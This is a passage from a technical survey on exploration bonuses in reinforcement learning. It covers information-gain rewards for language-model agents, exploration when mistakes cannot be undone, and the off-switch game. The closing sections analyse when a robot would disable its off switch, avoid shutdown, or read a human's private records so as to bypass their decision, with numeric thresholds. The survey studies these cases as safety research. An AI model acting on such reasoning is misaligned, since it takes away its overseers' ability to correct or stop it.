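They also fixed a prediction-error bonus in a test with a noisy TV. The agent moved along a row of eight states, with the TV near the start and the reward at the far end. When the bonus was large enough, the agent watched the TV and earned almost no reward. The researchers replaced the bonus with two potentials. One was the error of a fixed model in the current state, and the other was the best accuracy the agent's own model had reached on a fixed set of transitions. Over 20 runs, the agent found the reward sooner with these potentials than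 without any bonus. But the researchers had chosen the fixed model's errors by hand, and these were larger in the half of the row that contained the reward, so the first potential partly guided the agent toward it.

### Fading, constraints and separate policies

A simpler repair is to gradually reduce the weight on the bonus to zero during training. Once the weight reaches zero, the agent maximises only reward, so the best policy is the original one. The agent may still not find that policy, because if the bonus fades before the agent has discovered any reward, it has nothing left to guide it.

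In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) have the agent maximise reward plus bonus, but require it to earn as much reward as a policy that maximises reward alone. If the agent could meet this condition exactly, the bonus would only break ties between policies that are equally good at the task.

The highest achievable reward is unknown, so in practice their method trains a second policy on reward alone and compares the two. The first policy maximises

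(1 + α) × reward + bonus.

The method raises α when this policy earns less reward than the reward-only policy, and lowers α when it earns more. The agent is therefore compared only with the best reward-only policy it has found so far, which may be poor. The comparison is also approximate, because the method estimates each policy's reward from the other's experience and assumes that the two behave similarly.

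Chen and colleagues tested this on 61 Atari games, with random network distillation as the bonus. In a typical game, a run with a fixed bonus had a 49% chance of outscoring a run with no bonus, so the bonus didn't help overall. With the constraint, the chance was 65%. The constrained agent also had a 59% chance of beating an agent whose bonus faded on a fixed schedule. No single schedule fixed in advance would suit all the games. In most, α rose during training, which has much the same effect as fading the bonus. In a few, such as Carnival, α fell, and the agent's score jumped late in training as it explored more.

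A third approach is to train one policy to explore and a second to maximise reward using the explorer's experience. The bonus isn't part of the second policy's objective, so it can't change which policy is best under that objective. But the second policy can learn only from what the explorer tries, and the reward lost while exploring still matters if the agent is already in use.

Chen and colleagues adapted a method of this kind by Lukas Schäfer and colleagues, which keeps the two policies similar. The table shows average scores, relative to an agent trained on reward alone, on the games where the original bonus beats no bonus.

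| Method | Mean score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bonus | 385 | 86 to 757 |
| Fixed bonus, rescaled rewards | 427 | 87 to 852 |
| Fading bonus | 384 | 84 to 753 |
| Separate exploring policy | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| Constraint | 436 | 109 to 875 |

The intervals are too wide to rank the four high-scoring methods. The separate explorer clearly did worse, perhaps because it had to stay close to a reward-only policy that had found very little. Its result is therefore weak evidence about explorers that are free to behave differently. How well the constraint works also depends on the bonus, and its gains were less consistent in preliminary tests with a different bonus.

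### Information rewards for language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have used information rewards to train language models that search the web or question a user before answering. A common training method has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that task. In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that early in training, all attempts scored the same in 31% to 81% of groups, depending on the model and the benchmark.

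*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) rewards each search by how much it raises the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If one search raises that probability from 2% to 10% and the next raises it to 60%, they earn ln 5 = 1.61 and ln 6 = 1.79. For longer answers, the researchers average over the words or word fragments. Averaged over all the answers and search results that the model considers possible, this reward would be the information gain about the answer. Because the researchers use only the true answer, a search that makes the model more confident in a wrong one usually earns a negative reward.

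The experiments used two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, which were trained and then tested on seven sets of questions. Scores out of 100 measure how closely the words of the model's answers match those of the correct answers.

| Training reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

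Information gain alone did slightly better than the final-answer reward alone. But the information-gain measure already contains the correct answer, so this result is not evidence that curiosity is enough. Needing the correct answer also limits the method to questions whose answers the trainers know.

The unscaled rewards for a series of searches add up to the total rise in log-probability, so the model can't earn extra reward by losing confidence and regaining it. But they are not a complete potential-based bonus, because nothing cancels the potential at the end. The researchers also subtract the group's average from each reward, which makes the total depend on how many searches the model runs.

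*TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) turns nearly the same measure into a true potential. A frozen copy of the model estimates the log-probability of a correct answer, and the potential is set to zero when the model finishes. As in the Tiger example, the last step earns a bonus for whatever uncertainty remains, so the total bonus is the same for every way of answering a given question. Compared with the same training method using only the final answer, *TIPS* raised the share of exactly correct answers from 37.3% to 41.7% for the larger model and from 30.2% to 33.6% for the smaller one.

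*IG-Search* (2026) also ties its reward to the correct answer, by comparing the model's confidence in that answer after reading the search results with its confidence after reading random documents. Its 3-billion-parameter model answered 43.0% of questions exactly right, 1.6 percentage points more than the best method that scored only whole attempts.

Kong and colleagues reward a question or action without using the correct answer. The reward measures how much the reply changes the probability of the model's next action, compared with replacing the reply with "No information found". They prove that the average reward equals the mutual information between the reply and the next action, but the proof compares the action's probability with its average over all possible replies, not with its probability after the placeholder. A model that said "thank you" after every real reply but not after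 the placeholder would earn a reward even though its next action revealed nothing about which reply it received.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model on this reward alone raised its average score across three benchmarks only from 0.267 to 0.312. Three earlier training methods scored 0.395 to 0.410, and training on this reward together with the task reward scored 0.455. Kong and colleagues also prove that a model needs a minimum amount of information to reliably identify what a user wants. To identify one of eight equally likely requests 90% of the time, it needs at least about 1.56 nats, though it can gather that much and still fail at the task.

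The combined version reduces the weight on information when attempts at the same task receive different scores, since the task reward can then guide learning. When the researchers kept the weight fixed, the average fell to 0.400, and the model asked more generic, open-ended questions and had longer conversations. Their rule fades the bonus in response to the task, but it doesn't remove the bonus once the model has mastered the task, because when every attempt succeeds, the scores are again identical and the weight on information returns to its maximum.

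## Exploring when mistakes are permanent

An agent with a badly chosen exploration bonus loses reward, but it can still do well later if it can recover from whatever it tries. Most guarantees about exploration depend on this. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that nearly all of learning theory assumes recoverable errors, for example because something regularly returns the agent to its starting point. But a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. If some actions can't be undone, an agent can lose most of its future reward by exploring too much, but it can also lose a lot by exploring too little.

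### Beliefs an agent never tests

The case for extra exploration starts with agents whose priors keep them away from the evidence that would correct those priors. AIXI, a theoretical agent Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, gives some prior probability to every environment a computer program could simulate and follows the Bayes-optimal policy for that prior, with no bonus for information.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that some priors stop AIXI from exploring at all. For any policy a computer could follow, they construct a "dogmatic" prior that gives a high probability to a world where departing from that policy leads to zero reward forever. While the agent follows the policy, this world looks exactly like an ordinary one, so the agent never sees evidence against it.

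Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the agent assigns a 91% probability to the punishing world. Departing from the policy is then worth at most 0.09 per step, so the agent follows the policy as long as it expects to earn more than that by doing so. If it earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets one digit in three right, the agent keeps following the policy even though random guesses would be right half the time. It learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not of those it avoids. Good's theorem doesn't help, because the agent can get the missing observation only by taking an action it expects to be punished for.

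Leike and Hutter consider such priors unnatural, though they know of no satisfactory test for a natural one. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show that an agent can also stop exploring under a less contrived prior. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another, which we can picture as pulling a lever, either always gives 0 or switches from 0 to 1 at some unknown step and stays there. The agent assigns a probability of one half to the lever never switching, and considers an early switch more likely than a late one.

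With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the lever at the first step is worth 0.5875 per step, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. But if the agent tries the lever at step 100 and gets no reward, it becomes 99% sure that the lever will never give one. Trying again is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never does. If the lever starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent gets only half of the available reward from then on.

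### Exploring in proportion to what remains to be learned

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding an exploration method such as Thompson sampling to AIXI can alleviate the problem. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) gives a stronger guarantee for Inq, an "inquisitive reinforcement learner". Inq uses information gain to decide how often to explore, rather than adding it to its reward.

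At each step, Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m. Each is the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain about which environment the agent is in, as a knowledge-seeking agent would choose. Inq follows an expedition's next action with probability

min { 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × information gain },

where the designer chooses the constant η. The first expression keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. Inq may also continue an expedition that it could have begun a few steps earlier, so it always has some chance of completing a long one. The rest of the time, it maximises expected reward.

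After the failed try at step 100, the information gain from trying the lever again rises from almost zero towards 0.055 nats, because the lever is more likely to have started giving rewards the longer the agent waits. With η set to 1, Inq's chance of trying the lever at each step rises to at least about 5%, so Inq will eventually try it again.

Cohen and colleagues prove that in any computable environment, Inq's expected future reward approaches, with probability 1, the best that any policy could achieve from the same position. They assume that the prior has finite entropy and gives the true environment nonzero probability, and that Inq does not become more and more far-sighted. Inq keeps making any expedition that promises much information, but the prior's entropy limits how much it can expect to learn in total, so the gain from every expedition shrinks to zero. Inq can then predict the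 results of even the actions it rarely takes, so it can choose the best one.

Inq has to explore at random, because Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy can have this guarantee. A fixed schedule of random exploration isn't enough either. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t never stops exploring, but if some fact is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it will explore at one of those steps on average.

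### Why such an agent tries everything

Inq's guarantee compares Inq with the best policy *from the same position*. An agent that has destroyed itself meets this standard, since no policy could do better from there. Leike and Hutter had already warned that an agent can satisfy a similar guarantee by walking into traps. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent with the guarantee can't avoid something like this.

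Their theorem assumes that the agent is certain to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment, and that its actual environment never offers it the prospect of near-maximum reward forever, which they call the "No Heaven" assumption. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps meeting some recognisable situation in which a computable plan of fixed length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability.

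If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent must eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its normal capacity before it could no longer destroy itself.

To prove the theorem, suppose the agent gives up on some plan after trying it n times. Another environment could have behaved identically so far, but give maximum reward forever after the next try. The agent can't tell the two apart, so in the second environment it would fall short forever, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore keep trying every plan for as long as the opportunity keeps arising. If a plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500.

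### One fatal lever

Suppose an agent can press a button that gives a reward of 0.8 per day or pull a lever that nobody has ever pulled. The agent is 99.9% sure that the lever would destroy it and end all reward. Otherwise, the lever would give a reward of 1 per day forever. The discount factor is 0.99 per day.

| Policy | Daily reward if the lever is fatal | Daily reward if the lever pays | Expected discounted total | Counts as becoming optimal in both worlds |
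|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never pull the lever | 0.8 | 0.8 | 80 | No |
| Pull the lever | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | Yes |

The Bayes-optimal agent never pulls the lever. If pulling it would have helped, this agent gets 0.2 less per day than it could have, forever, so it lacks the guarantee. An agent that pulls the lever has the guarantee even in the world where doing so destroys it.

Pulling the lever has an information gain of 0.0079 nats, which doesn't shrink while the agent leaves the lever alone. An agent that pulled the lever each day with a probability equal to this gain would take about 126 days on average to pull it, and Inq's longer expeditions would make this happen sooner. An agent that added an information bonus to its reward would leave the lever alone unless the bonus exceeded about 10,100 units of reward per nat. A moderate bonus is therefore much safer here than Inq's method, but it doesn't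 guarantee that the agent will ever correct a false belief.

The agent with a dogmatic prior and the agent that rightly fears the lever have the same kind of evidence: each expects disaster from something it has never tried, and can only find out whether it is right by trying it. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two worlds in which the safe action and the fatal one are swapped. Every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of them, so an agent needs prior knowledge or outside help to do well in both.

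The theorem on exploration and destruction has no deadline, so the agent may survive for a very long time. Being "incapacitated" can also be better than it sounds, since an agent that happened to lock the lever away before pulling it would have made that kind of destruction inaccessible. But the theorem gives designers a reason not to demand optimal behaviour in every possible environment. AIXI doesn't always behave optimally in that sense, and Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable for AIXI to decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

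### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. The probability that it defers depends on how much it expects to learn from the mentor's behaviour, both about the environment and about the mentor's policy. They prove that this probability falls to zero and that Mentee eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would.

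In a test of Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid, some cells dispensed rewards and others trapped the agent and gave it −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor, Inq and two other agents that explored for themselves. Those three exploring agents kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 7% of steps.

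In the fatal lever example, Mentee would learn that its mentor presses the button, and further deferring would teach it nothing about the lever. The guarantee is therefore modest. Even if the lever would have given a reward, Mentee may never find out. Only its exploration is safe, because while maximising reward it could still misjudge an unfamiliar action and destroy itself.

### Exploring where losses are bounded

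Another approach lets the agent explore for itself, but only where it can recover. Cohen and colleagues mention methods in which the agent takes an action only if it can probably return to its current state afterwards, or if the action will probably lead to a state similar to ones it has already seen. If the agent knew that it could lose at most 5 units of reward by pulling the lever, it could reasonably pull it to find out what it does, because a lever that produced reward would make up the loss in 25 days.

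However, the agent has to know this limit before it acts, and it can't safely learn it by exploring. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children. Parents try to create surroundings where "breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not", until the child can judge which unknown things are too dangerous to try.

### Asking before acting

An agent can also ask about a particular action before taking it. Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses about its environment and its advisor. It acts itself only if, under every hypothesis it still considers, the advisor might have chosen the same action. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act. The advisor must avoid traps and have some chance of choosing the best action. If the agent's planning horizon is 16 times as long, the limit on its regret is only 8 times as high, and it delegates about twice as many times.

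Without such a list, the agent needs another way to tell when to ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an agent must either keep asking or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor could always avoid one. They avoid this result by assuming that the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and that advice carries over between similar situations. Their agent asks when the mentor has not recommended the action it is considering in a similar enough situation. An exploration bonus would instead encourage an agent to experiment in unfamiliar situations. Over long periods, their agent's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero.

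The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to agents that must also earn reward. The number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions with one feature and 530,000 with ten. The theorem therefore guarantees little independence from asking questions when situations take many features to describe, unless the agent runs for a very long time.

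### The off-switch game

An agent may also need to ask because it doesn't know what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot with a plan whose utility to a human, U, is known to the human but not to the robot. The robot wants to maximise the human's utility. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off. A rational human allows the plan only if U isn't negative, so

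incentive to defer = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs. This is the decision value of learning whether the plan is good. By Good's theorem, it is never negative.

Suppose a good plan is worth 10 and a bad one −40. The table also covers a human who makes the wrong choice 5% of the time.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a reliable human | Value of deferring to the fallible human | Information gain from the fallible human's choice (nats) |
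|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.00 | 9.00 | 8.35 | 0.206 |
| 99% | 9.50 | 9.90 | 9.39 | 0.026 |
| 99.99% | 9.995 | 9.999 | 9.499 | 0.0003 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.50 | 0 |

The robot has less incentive to defer to a reliable human as it becomes more confident, and none once it is certain. With the fallible human, it does better to disable its off switch once it is more than 98.7% confident. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that if the human isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

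A robot is sometimes right to ignore a human. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a large red off switch. But ignoring a human is dangerous when the robot is confident and wrong.

Deference can also fail when the robot knows things the human doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show that such a robot sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational. Limited communication between the two never lowers their expected utility but can make the robot defer less often.

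### Whether an information bonus would preserve deference

A designer might try to keep the robot deferring by giving it a bonus for information about the human's preferences. With the fallible human, a bonus of about 4.5 units of utility per nat is enough when the robot is 99% confident. At 99.99%, the bonus must be about 1,870. When the robot is certain, no bonus is large enough, because the human's choice gives it no information. A bonus can make an agent test a belief it considers unlikely to be wrong, as Inq does, but only if the agent assigns some probability to being wrong.

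The bonus also rewards information from any source. Suppose the robot is 90% confident that its plan is good, and could disable its switch and read the human's private records to learn for certain. Doing so has an expected value of 9 and yields 0.325 nats, while deferring to the fallible human has an expected value of 8.35 and yields 0.206 nats. Bypassing the human is already the better option for the robot, and the bonus widens the gap. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's decision is the only source of information about preferences in their model, and that a robot with other sources might disable its switch first and learn afterwards.

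A designer could instead make the robot less certain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that this strengthens the robot's incentive to defer but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an AI might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. An information bonus could address the first problem but not the second, because the AI would also earn the bonus for becoming confident in the wrong preferences.

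In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to make a robot accept shutdown by adding a correction to its utility function, without relying on the robot's uncertainty. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this could at best make the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.
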